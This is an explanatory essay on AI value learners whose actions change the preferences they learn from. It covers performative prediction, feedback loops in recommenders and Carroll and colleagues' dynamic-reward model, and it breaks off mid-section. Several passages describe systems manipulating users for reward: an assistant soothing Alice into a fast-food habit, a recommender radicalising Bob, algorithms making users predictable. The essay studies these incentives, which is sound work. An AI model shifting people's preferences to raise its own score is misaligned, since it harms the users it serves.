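# Value learners whose own actions change the preferences they are learning

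## What happens when a system changes the preferences it is learning?

A value learner is an AI system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour or feedback and acts to satisfy them. Examples include a recommender that picks the next video on a website and an AI assistant trained on people's judgements of its answers. The system acts on the same people whose preferences it is learning, so its actions can change those preferences. Most work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act according to human preferences) has left out this possibility.

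*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she asks it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instructions or her present one.

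Suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that in training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The best policy for that objective is to ignore her first request, calm her down and support a steady fast-food habit. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses the way the assistant changed her, though the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified.

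Nothing in this assistant malfunctioned. It did what its objective rewarded, and whether anything went wrong depends on which Alice one asks.

### Preferences, rewards and feedback

To economists and AI researchers, a preference is a ranking. Alice prefers salad to a burger if she ranks a future with the salad above one with the burger. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) ranks whole futures, as if a person could watch two films of her possible life and say which she would rather live. He does this because everyday choices are unclear evidence of what people prefer. A school-leaver choosing between becoming a librarian and a coal miner may not know whether she minds coal dust, or whether the local mine will stay open.

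A reward function turns a ranking into numbers. It is a rule that scores outcomes, and here it stands in for what the person wants. Reinforcement learning then trains a system, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the system is in some situation s, takes an action a and lands in a new situation s′, and the reward function R gives that step a score, R(s, a, s′). Training looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of this total as large as possible:

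R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

(The adding-up is a mathematical convenience, as Russell points out. Someone may prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five moments worth 10 each, though the total is lower.)

Designers can write R down for chess but not for "help Alice", so there they estimate it from people. Recommenders generally use engagement, such as clicks, as the score. Developers of AI assistants use learning from human feedback, in which people compare the system's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning then tunes the system to score well on the reward model.

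The sum above uses the same function R in every term, which is the fixed-preference assumption. Carroll and colleagues find this assumption throughout existing alignment techniques, which give the person one reward function that never changes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in both theory and practice, and notes that the approach's proponents list preference change among its difficulties.

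Assuming that a person's preferences stay fixed probably does little harm in a ten-minute task. Over months, though, preferences can change, and every score comes from a particular person at a particular moment. A click reflects the user's preferences when she clicks, while a comparison of finished answers comes from someone whose preferences those answers may already have changed. A designer who writes down a single reward function R has therefore chosen which version of the person to learn from, perhaps without noticing.

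### Russell on machines that learn what people want

Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, had raised the problem five years earlier. In *Human Compatible*, he mainly criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. He proposes three principles instead, which he repeats in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is "to maximize the realization of human preferences", it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

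*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) sets out the formal version, called an assistance game. In the simplest one, a human and a robot work towards the same reward function, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it by watching what the human does, says or leaves undone. Such a robot has reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot was about to do something unwelcome.

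A system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour has to allow for mistakes. The Go champion Lee Sedol played losing moves against the program AlphaGo, and an observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell proposes assuming only a minimum of rationality, which is that people generally make the right choice when it is obvious. On that assumption, someone who keeps taking a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money.

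In all of this, the reward function stays fixed while the robot learns about it. Russell lists extensions of the game to humans who reason imperfectly and to humans who do not know their own preferences, but he includes humans whose preferences change among the open problems.

### The predictable clicker

Russell's most alarming example of preference change, in the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, involves machines of the old, fixed-objective kind: the algorithms that select content on social media. Platforms typically build them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell says the way to do this is to change users' preferences to make the users more predictable, rather than to show them things they like, because a platform can show predictable users items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be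 more predictable in this way, so the algorithm pushes users towards the extremes.

Russell states this with varying confidence. In the book, he asserts it outright and counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In the podcast interview, he says the algorithms "seem to have figured out" that they can do it. In the essay, he still says that such algorithms will learn to manipulate people, but only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. The essay cites a 2019 *Wired* article, co-written by Russell, that calls for algorithms to be tested in trials like those for drugs.

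The argument holds only if several conditions are met. Predictable users have to click more, but someone who reliably ignores everything is also predictable. Extreme users have to be the more predictable ones, but Russell allows that there may be a category of article that die-hard centrists reliably click on. The deployed system also has to look far enough ahead to benefit from changing the user. Whether these conditions hold has to be tested by experiment and measurement, since a plausible mechanism doesn't establish them.

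### Time and change

Russell returns to the subject in the chapter "Complications: Us", starting with the case for letting preferences change. Nobody today would want a machine to implement the preferences of second-century Romans, such as their taste for gladiator fights, and later generations may find present attitudes to animals just as repulsive. He thinks his three principles handle this naturally, because they require the machine to serve the current preferences of people now alive.

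That addresses the problem of a machine with outdated morals. It helps Alice less, because an assistant that changes what she wants and then gives her what she now wants is following her current preferences exactly.

Russell writes that a machine might deliberately modify people's preferences simply because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Designers cannot solve this by forbidding machines to change preferences at all, because every experience changes preferences a little and machines change people's experiences. Even the presence of a useful household robot would probably have some effect.

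He does distinguish preference change from what he calls preference update. His example of an update is tasting durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage. He deliberately avoided tasting it before the book came out. If he tried it, he would learn something about his preferences that was already true. Preference change brings no such evidence, and his extreme examples of it are drugs and brain surgery.

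Preference change bothers Russell for two reasons. First, it is unclear whether a decision should be governed by the preferences a person has when she makes it or those she will have afterwards. Doctors already face this problem, because people's wishes about medical treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they fall seriously ill. Second, it is hard to see why a rational person would ever choose to change her preferences. If Harriet, the human in the book's examples, prefers A to B, why would she go through an experience she knows will make her pick B? Yet people could hardly do without preference change. Russell observes in *If We Succeed* that newborn infants lack anything like an adult's preferences and must get them from somewhere, probably in part by absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of those around them.

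As a solution, Russell tentatively suggests that machines learn which processes of preference change people find acceptable, rather than which preferences people want to end up with. Someone who says she would like to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake, and needs help acting on that preference. Acceptable processes might include travel, living in a community that seriously debates many moral traditions, or spending time alone to think. Russell calls a process preference-neutral when one does not expect it to push one's preferences in any particular direction, and admits that some people will strongly dispute that his examples are neutral.

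He calls these attitudes to processes "meta-preferences". "Preference-change preferences" is a clearer name, since a meta-preference can also be a preference about which preferences to have. More recently, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses meta-preferences to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and bases the reward on a separate estimate of the person's well-being.

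Russell gives no procedure by which a machine would learn these attitudes. He also does not say who decides whether a process is neutral, or what happens if the machine has already influenced those attitudes. In *If We Succeed* he asks whether the machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035 or some average over time. He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that researchers can overcome this obstacle and the others, and moves on to how society would adopt the technology. He ends the chapter in *Human Compatible* by discussing the temptation to engineer better preferences wholesale, with more altruism and less envy, and advises extreme caution.

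### Revealing, informing and shifting

The distinction between update and change is too coarse to separate the things that might have happened to Alice. Suppose that after six months with the assistant, she orders fast food most nights and rates the service highly. At least four different histories could have led to this.

The assistant may have revealed a preference. Perhaps she always cared more about enjoying her food than about her health, made her first request out of guilt, and realized this when the assistant asked the right questions. In that case, her preferences did not change, and both she and the assistant now know more about them.

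The system may have informed her, for example by passing on test results showing that her health problems had nothing to do with her diet. She wants to be well as much as before, but she picks different food because she knows more.

The assistant may have shifted her preferences as a side effect. Because ordering became effortless, she did it more often and acquired the taste. The assistant would have made ordering just as easy even if her tastes had never changed.

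The assistant may instead have shifted Alice's preferences because doing so was rewarded. In the version Carroll and colleagues describe, soothing Alice raised her later satisfaction, so training reinforced the soothing. If her worries had been impossible to change, the assistant would have learned to do something else.

An induced preference shift is a change in a person's preferences that the system's actions cause. Some of these shifts are only side effects, while others raise the system's score and so shape what it does. The second kind requires no intention or plan, only an objective that gives a higher score once Alice's preferences have changed.

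A system that learns from behaviour will struggle to tell the four histories apart, because each leaves the same record of burgers and good ratings. This is awkward for Russell's third principle, because if behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, a preference the system produced counts as much as one Alice already had.

The boundaries between these categories are also unclear in some cases. Carroll's Alice has real health problems, so soothing her looks bad, but if her worries were groundless, the same words might have been useful information. Carroll and colleagues' formal model, in which the reward function can change, groups a person's beliefs and emotions with her preferences, so informing her can count as influence just as changing her preferences does. They do not treat influence as bad in itself. It may be the main thing users want from a tutoring program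 or therapy chatbot.

Even if someone could reconstruct exactly what happened to Alice, two questions of value would remain. The first is which of her changing preferences the assistant should serve: those she had when she first asked for help, those she has now, those she would have reached without it, or some mixture. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the old problem of weighing different people's preferences against one another, with the added difficulty that the system can alter the preferences it has to weigh. The second is how much Alice's eventual approval of what the assistant did to her should count, given that the assistant helped produce that approval.

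## How can a prediction change the person it is about?

When a recommender predicts that a user will enjoy a video, it puts the video near the top of her page, where she is more likely to watch it. This helps make the prediction true. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a navigation app reports that a road is clear and so many drivers switch to it that the road fills up. Researchers call both effects performativity, meaning that a prediction influences what it predicts.

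*Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, we can graph the outcome that each forecast would cause. If the line has no jumps, it must somewhere meet the diagonal on which forecast and outcome are equal, and that forecast will be correct after publication. The line may meet the diagonal in several places, in which case several forecasts would each come true, and each would bring about a different future.

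### A model that shapes its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Ordinary training assumes a fixed source of data. Developers collect examples and choose the model with the lowest average loss, a number that measures how bad its errors are. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that will appear once someone deploys the model with settings θ. One of their examples is a bank that predicts that an applicant will default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. (When a learning algorithm causes a change in its own inputs in this way, some experimenters speak of auto-induced distributional shift.)

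The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z, θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The settings θ appear twice because they affect both how well the model fits the data and which data there are to fit. This gives two standards for a good model. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the candidates, taking into account the effects of deploying each one.

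Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that to check stability, one only has to deploy the model, collect the resulting data and see whether another model would fit them better. To confirm that a model is optimal, one would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

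D(θ) describes data, which can change even when preferences don't. Users may click on different things because their tastes have shifted, or only because different things are now at the top of the page.

### A worked example

Suppose a recommender predicts how much a user will enjoy political videos. On its scale, 0 means indifference and negative numbers mean dislike. Her enjoyment varies from day to day. The system makes a single prediction p, between 0 and 1, and the higher p is, the more of these videos it shows her. At p = 0 it shows her none. Her taste responds as follows (the numbers are invented):

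- average taste = 0.2 + 0.5p
- variance = 0.25 − 0.1p

The variance measures how much her enjoyment swings around its average. So the more political videos she sees, the more she likes them and the steadier her liking becomes. If the loss is the squared error, the performative risk is the variance plus the square of the gap between her average taste and the prediction:

PR(p) = 0.25 − 0.1p + (0.2 − 0.5p)²

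| Prediction | Her average taste | Variance | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The system starts by predicting 0, and her average taste is then 0.2. The average is the best single prediction for squared error, so the developers retrain and get 0.2. That raises her average to 0.3, so they retrain again and get 0.3, then 0.35, and so on. The predictions settle at the stable point of 0.4, where her average taste is also 0.4. The risk there is 0.21, all of it from her day-to-day swings, which no single prediction could remove.

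The risk is lowest, at 0.20, when the system predicts 0.6, which moves her average taste to 0.5. The system now overestimates her enjoyment by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the risk, but her steadier taste subtracts 0.02, so the system can lower its error by changing her taste.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing performative risk. Learning means fitting the current data, and steering means moving to data that are easier to fit. On the data from the stable point, predicting 0.6 would have a risk of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for predicting 0.4. Steering then lowers the risk of predicting 0.6 by 0.05, to 0.20.

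Ordinary retraining would never find this optimum. If the developers started at 0.6, they would see an average of 0.5, retrain to 0.5, then to 0.45, and drift back to 0.4. They could find the optimum by comparing deployed versions in a trial that gave some users a prediction of 0.4 and others 0.6. If the trial lasted long enough for users' tastes to respond, 0.6 would do better, even if nobody running the trial knew why.

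The gap between 0.4 and 0.6 exists only because the variance shrinks. If the variance were constant, the stable and optimal predictions would both be 0.4. If it rose by 0.1p instead of falling, the optimal prediction would be 0.2, and her average taste would be 0.3. The optimal prediction differs from the stable one in whichever direction makes her easier to predict.

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome automatically shrinks as its probability moves away from 50%. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. With one choice of their parameters, the coin lands heads 75% of the time at the stable point and about 77% at the optimum, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Clicks are also yes-or-no outcomes, so the same reasoning supports one step in Russell's argument about social media, that users with extreme habits are more predictable,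 but not the further step that predictable users click more.

The system can reach a stable point and still have changed the user's taste. Her taste there is 0.4, twice what it was when the system showed her no political videos. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers "an apt metaphor for stable points", since developers never see data at such a point that would make them doubt the model. So a predictor's accuracy is poor evidence that it has had no influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that actively shape outcomes, yet no efficient test can tell their predictions apart from the true outcomes.

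### When retraining settles down

In the example, each round of retraining halved the distance to 0.4 because the user's average taste moves only half as far as the prediction does. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this using three quantities.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' settings differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The earth mover's distance measures this difference in the data as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The strong convexity of the loss, γ, is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, and it ensures that each set of data has one best model. The smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change by one unit.

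Retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error on a single number, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires the data to shift by less than the prediction does. If the user's average taste were 0.2 + 1.2p, where p is the model's prediction, retraining from p = 0 would produce 0.2, then 0.44, then 0.73, and the predictions would keep rising until something outside the model stopped them.

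Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the conditions is dropped, there are cases in which retraining never settles. In one such case, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports that such jumps in outcomes at a cutoff are common in practice. For example, public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and data from Wisconsin show a jump in graduation rates at that cutoff.

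When influence is this strong or this abrupt, a single stable model may not exist, or finding it may be computationally intractable. Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by having developers choose at random among several models. They start from any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A random choice among all the models the algorithm has deployed is then approximately stable, however people respond. In the example that flips between 0 and 1, a system could predict just above one half and just below it equally often. Half the outcomes would then be 0 and half 1, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better.

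Farina and Perdomo think this explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. However, this is reassuring only about the models. By the time a system is stable and its errors no longer prompt developers to change it, people may have changed a lot.

Perdomo and colleagues show that, for suitable losses, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to ε, which measures how strongly people respond to predictions. So if people respond only weakly, the optimal model is close to the one retraining reaches, even though the optimal model can benefit from steering people.

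The basic theory also leaves out memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it assumes that the environment responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. In the worked example, the user's average taste would return to 0.2 as soon as the system stopped showing her political videos, but real tastes may not change back so easily. Later versions of the theory let the data depend on the whole history of deployments. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds outside events that shift the data along with the system. A developer who sees users' clicks change during an election campaign can't assume that the recommender caused all of the change or none of it.

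### The power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm could move people if it tried. They consider every action open to the firm, such as deploying a new ranking algorithm. For each action, they take the expected difference between each user's data under that action and the user's data now, and average this over all users. Performative power, P, is the largest such average:

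P = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is user u's present data, z_f(u) is what her data would be under action f, and dist is whichever measure of difference matters to the investigator. If the recommender in the example currently predicts 0.4 and can switch to any prediction between 0 and 1, the largest change it can cause is to raise her average taste from 0.4 to 0.7, so its performative power measured on average taste is 0.3.

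Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that trains on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where P is the firm's performative power and L measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data. A firm with little power therefore has little to gain from steering, but the bound doesn't determine whether a firm with a lot of power would gain. Whether a particular system would gain by influencing its users also depends on its objective and on how far ahead it looks.

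"Performative Power" uses a simple market model in which monopoly and personalisation increase performative power, while competition and good alternatives reduce it. When two firms offer interchangeable services, it can fall to zero. But the people in this model deliberately change their data to get a favourable decision, as a video maker might change the length of her videos to suit a ranking algorithm. The model doesn't cover viewers whose tastes drift without their noticing, so it is weak evidence that competition would protect them.

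Another of their results is closer to the worked example. If firms with the same objective share users evenly, their models approach the stable point for the whole market as the number of firms grows, while a monopolist would choose the optimum. Many small recommenders would therefore predict about 0.4, and a single large one would predict 0.6. Competition would remove the extra push from 0.4 to 0.6, but the user's taste would still be double its original level.

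*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 participants over five months, covering about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the drop in clicks reached 66%.

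The researchers note that the rearrangement would have had no effect if stable preferences alone determined clicks. Position accounts for a large share of clicks, which is a problem for any value learner that treats them as evidence of what people want. But the experiment measured clicks on particular searches, and it gives no evidence that anyone's lasting tastes changed.

### Changing people makes them harder to learn about

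Influence also affects what a system can learn. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study a model that developers train on a sample of people and then use on a wider population, when either group may react to its predictions. They prove upper limits on the model's error, and show that the guarantee for everyone else weakens as a larger share of the sample's data changes in response to the predictions. If people respond strongly enough, the limit grows exponentially with the number of times the model is retrained on the changed sample. In the worst case, which the researchers call an "empirical echo chamber", people in the sample act in ways that confirm the predictions while the rest of the population does the opposite.

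An example of this uses German employment records and a hypothetical job centre that relies on predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded characteristic within two weeks. After one round of retraining, the theory guarantees with 95% confidence that the model's error on the whole population will exceed its error on the sample by no more than 0.30 units of logistic loss. (Guessing 50% for every person would give a loss of about 0.69.) Ordinary sampling uncertainty accounts for 0.01 of that limit, and the 3% of people whose data changed account for the other 0.29.

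These figures are worst-case limits, so the real error could be far smaller. The researchers had no record of actual predictions, so they treated changes in the records as if predictions had caused them. In a second exercise, they simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, assuming it always worked. The guarantee weakened as more people received training.

The same trade-off should apply to preferences. The more an assistant changes its early users, the less their later behaviour reveals about people it has not yet affected. Their changed behaviour still shows how strongly people respond. Rodemann and colleagues therefore get their best guarantee by keeping the first model, trained before any influence, and using the later data only to estimate how much the population will react when that model is deployed.

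### Feedback loops without a motive

In the worked example, changing the user's preferences lowered the system's error. But a system can change people even if nothing in its objective rewards the change, or if it has no objective at all. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) show this in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* with a simulated user whose interests do carry over from one step to the next.

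The user has an interest score for each item, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. The higher the score, the more likely she is to click when the system shows her the item. At a score of 1 she clicks 73% of the time, and at −1 she clicks 27% of the time. Each item also has its own step size. For an item with a positive step, a click raises her interest by that amount and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. Liking therefore leads to clicking, which leads to more liking, while mild dislike deepens in the same way. (For an item with a negative step, clicking bores her, and her interest tends back towards zero.)

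Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They prove that interest in an item shown repeatedly degenerates under quite mild conditions, namely if interest above some level always has some chance of rising further and interest below it always has some chance of falling further. If steps are also limited in size and extreme interests become more extreme on average at some minimum rate, interest eventually goes to one extreme and stays there.

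The researchers then compared five recommenders over 5,000 simulated rounds, showing the user five of 100 items in each round. One chose items at random. Two were standard learning algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, which balance showing items that have done well against trying uncertain ones. An "oracle" had access to the user's exact interests and showed her the five items she currently liked most. An "optimal oracle" showed her the five items with the largest steps, regardless of her current interests.

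The user's interests drifted under all five recommenders. They changed most slowly under random recommendation, which had no objective and used no information about her. They changed faster under UCB, faster still under Thompson sampling and then the oracle, and fastest by far under the optimal oracle. Under every recommender except the random one, both her strongest interests and the items she saw soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. Knowing exactly what she wanted, as a value learner is supposed to, made her interests change faster.

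Adding a little randomness to the oracle's choices sped up the drift in interests, because it helped the oracle find items that shifted them in larger steps. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift. When enough new items were added to the catalogue, the random recommender and the two learning algorithms, which all explored, stopped driving interests to extremes because they no longer had to keep showing the same items. Under both oracles, the drift continued however fast the catalogue grew.

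Jiang and colleagues built the reinforcement into their simulated user, so their results show what would happen if people responded this way, but not whether they do. Their model also treats items as independent and, as they acknowledge, relies on interests that nobody can observe directly.

Both oracles changed the same user. The ordinary oracle showed her what she already liked, and her interests grew as a side effect. The optimal oracle chose items by how quickly her interest in them would grow, which collected the most clicks in the long run.

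## When does a system gain by changing its users?

Jiang and colleagues' optimal oracle got more clicks by changing its user. In general, determining when changing people raises a system's score requires a model in which preferences can change, a baseline for how they would have changed anyway, and a rule for adding up the scores. Carroll and colleagues provide all three in the paper that introduced Alice.

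### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next situation, and one reward function R. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- S, the situations s that the world can be in
- Θ, the cognitive states θ that the person can be in
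- A, the actions a open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the next situation is s′ and the person's next cognitive state is θ′, given the present ones and the system's action
- R_θ(s, a, s′), one reward function for each cognitive state θ

A cognitive state includes everything that affects the person's evaluations, such as her beliefs and moods. In practice, R_θ would be what developers got by running a reward-learning method on her while she was in state θ.

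The rule T lets an action change the person as well as the world. Each version of the person has her own reward function, which can score every step, even one the system took while she was in a different state. A step in an ordinary MDP has only one score, but here it may have several, and they can conflict.

Carroll and colleagues' main example has a user called Bob and a system that can expose him to conspiracy theories. The outside situation never changes, so only Bob's cognitive state matters. If the system shows him conspiracy content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or stays one. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state or stays in it. The two Bobs score the system's actions as follows:

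| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even at times when he has become a conspiracy theorist, so the best policy by his scores is to do nothing forever. Influenced Bob always wants it, even at times when he has stopped being one, so the best policy by his scores is to show the content forever. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when, as here, no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The question of what the system should do makes sense only after someone has decided whose scores to use.

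### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, written π_noop, under which the system takes a do-nothing action at every step. Let H be the optimisation horizon, the number of steps the system counts. Over those steps the person passes through a sequence of cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁ and so on up to θ_{H−1}. The natural evolution of her preferences is the probability of each such sequence under the inaction policy. A policy π influences her if it makes the probabilities different:

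P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person's preferences. If even one optimal policy lets them evolve naturally, there is no influence incentive.

This definition is broad. It counts a recommender as influencing a user if it keeps alive an interest she would have outgrown in a few months, even though her preferences stay the same. The definition also ignores whether the system gains anything from the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system whose objective is to act as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to shift people's preferences, every optimal policy for that objective shifts them, so there is an influence incentive even though the system gains nothing from the shift.

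Carroll and colleagues chose this breadth on purpose. Much of the earlier work on incentives counted only the changes a system could gain from and treated the rest as accidents, assuming that accidents are usually less harmful. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in real settings such as recommendation.

The baseline is harder to define outside toy examples. A recommender has no obvious way to do nothing, since the page has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranked items by users' votes would probably show it by default, but they concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default might change how much the same recommender counts as influencing people.

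### Bob, scored moment by moment

Suppose the system's objective scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step:

U_RT = R_{θ₀}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ₁}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, one of eight objectives they compare. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks maximises roughly this, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The objective also sounds fair, since the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it.

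Bob starts in his natural state. The first time the system shows him conspiracy content, he scores it −100. From then on he is in his influenced state and scores it 100 each time.

| Steps counted (H) | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first showing loses 110 points, because the system gets −100 when it could have had 10. Each later showing gains 90, because the system gets 100 rather than 10. One later showing is too few to recover the loss, but two are enough. At any horizon of three or more steps, the best policy therefore shows Bob the content at every step, and there is an influence incentive. Showing it at only some steps does worse, because each step of waiting loses 90 points and stopping after Bob has changed loses 200.

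Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. Bob's case then depends on whether the discounted gain from all the later steps, 90γ/(1 − γ), exceeds 110, which it does when γ is above 0.55. Values of 0.9 and higher are common in reinforcement learning.

Someone who likes the real-time objective could accept the result and argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist because 800 points is better than 100. Carroll and colleagues reply that this relies on two contested assumptions: that how well someone's life goes is the sum of how well its moments go, and that 100 points from influenced Bob measure the same thing as 100 points from natural Bob.

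If natural Bob truly hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should have scored it low enough to prevent it. How low depends on the horizon. Influence is a losing strategy over H steps only if his score is below 100 − 90H, which is −170 for three steps and −2,600 for thirty. But if natural Bob may adjust his score to get the outcome he wants, influenced Bob may do the same, and each can keep changing his score in response to the other forever.

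Another of Carroll and colleagues' games shows how much depends on comparing scores across versions of a person. In her initial cognitive state, she scores inaction 5 and influence 0. Influence moves her into a second state, where she scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by five points, so the game isn't normatively ambiguous. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points, while influencing her for nine steps and then leaving her alone earns 185. The whole gain comes from her scoring everything 20 points higher once she has changed. A system that learns from star ratings would gain in the same way if it could make its users rate more generously.

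Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same payoffs as Bob's. Diana is lying tired on the couch with her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she hates the nudges. When energised, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The trainer therefore gains from changing Diana exactly as the recommender gains from changing Bob, though many people would say only the trainer is helping.

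### Why a long enough horizon makes influence pay

Bob's game is small enough to check by hand. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers a wider class, with any finite number of situations and actions. The person has just two reward functions, which we can label "before" and "after". She starts with the first, and she moves to the second only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular situation that it is able to reach. Nothing is left to chance, and once she has changed she can't change back. (Bob's game falls just outside this class, because he recovers whenever the system stops.)

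Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an endless run, when the system follows policy π starting from situation s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting situation and s′ the situation just after the influence action. Theorem 1 states that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_after) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_before) > ε

for some positive ε, where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never influences her, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. Put in words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, then counting far enough ahead makes it optimal to change her.

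The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action and then follows π. Any loss on the way happens only once, so the loss per step approaches zero as the horizon grows, and the policy's long-run average equals what π earns from the changed person. Its lead over any policy that never influences her therefore grows with the horizon, by more than ε per step on average. Because there are only finitely many such policies, it outperforms all of them beyond some horizon.

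So without discounting, no one-off loss is large enough to protect the person. If converting Bob lost the system a million points rather than 110, gaining 90 a step would still make up for it in a little over 11,000 steps. Discounting can protect him, since for any fixed γ below 1 a large enough immediate loss outweighs all later gains.

The theorem's condition is demanding. A system gains by changing its users only if the changed users score higher, which Russell's argument about social media assumes without support. The theorem does not apply when the changed person scores no higher than the unchanged one. It also describes the best possible policy, which a trained system may never find.

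### Is it safer to count fewer steps?

Because a system benefits from influencing users only over time, an obvious precaution is to make it myopic, so that it considers only a single step. Carroll recommended this in earlier work, as have others. But some researchers had pointed to cases in which a one-step system still influences people, and one suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that the horizon matters in three ways.

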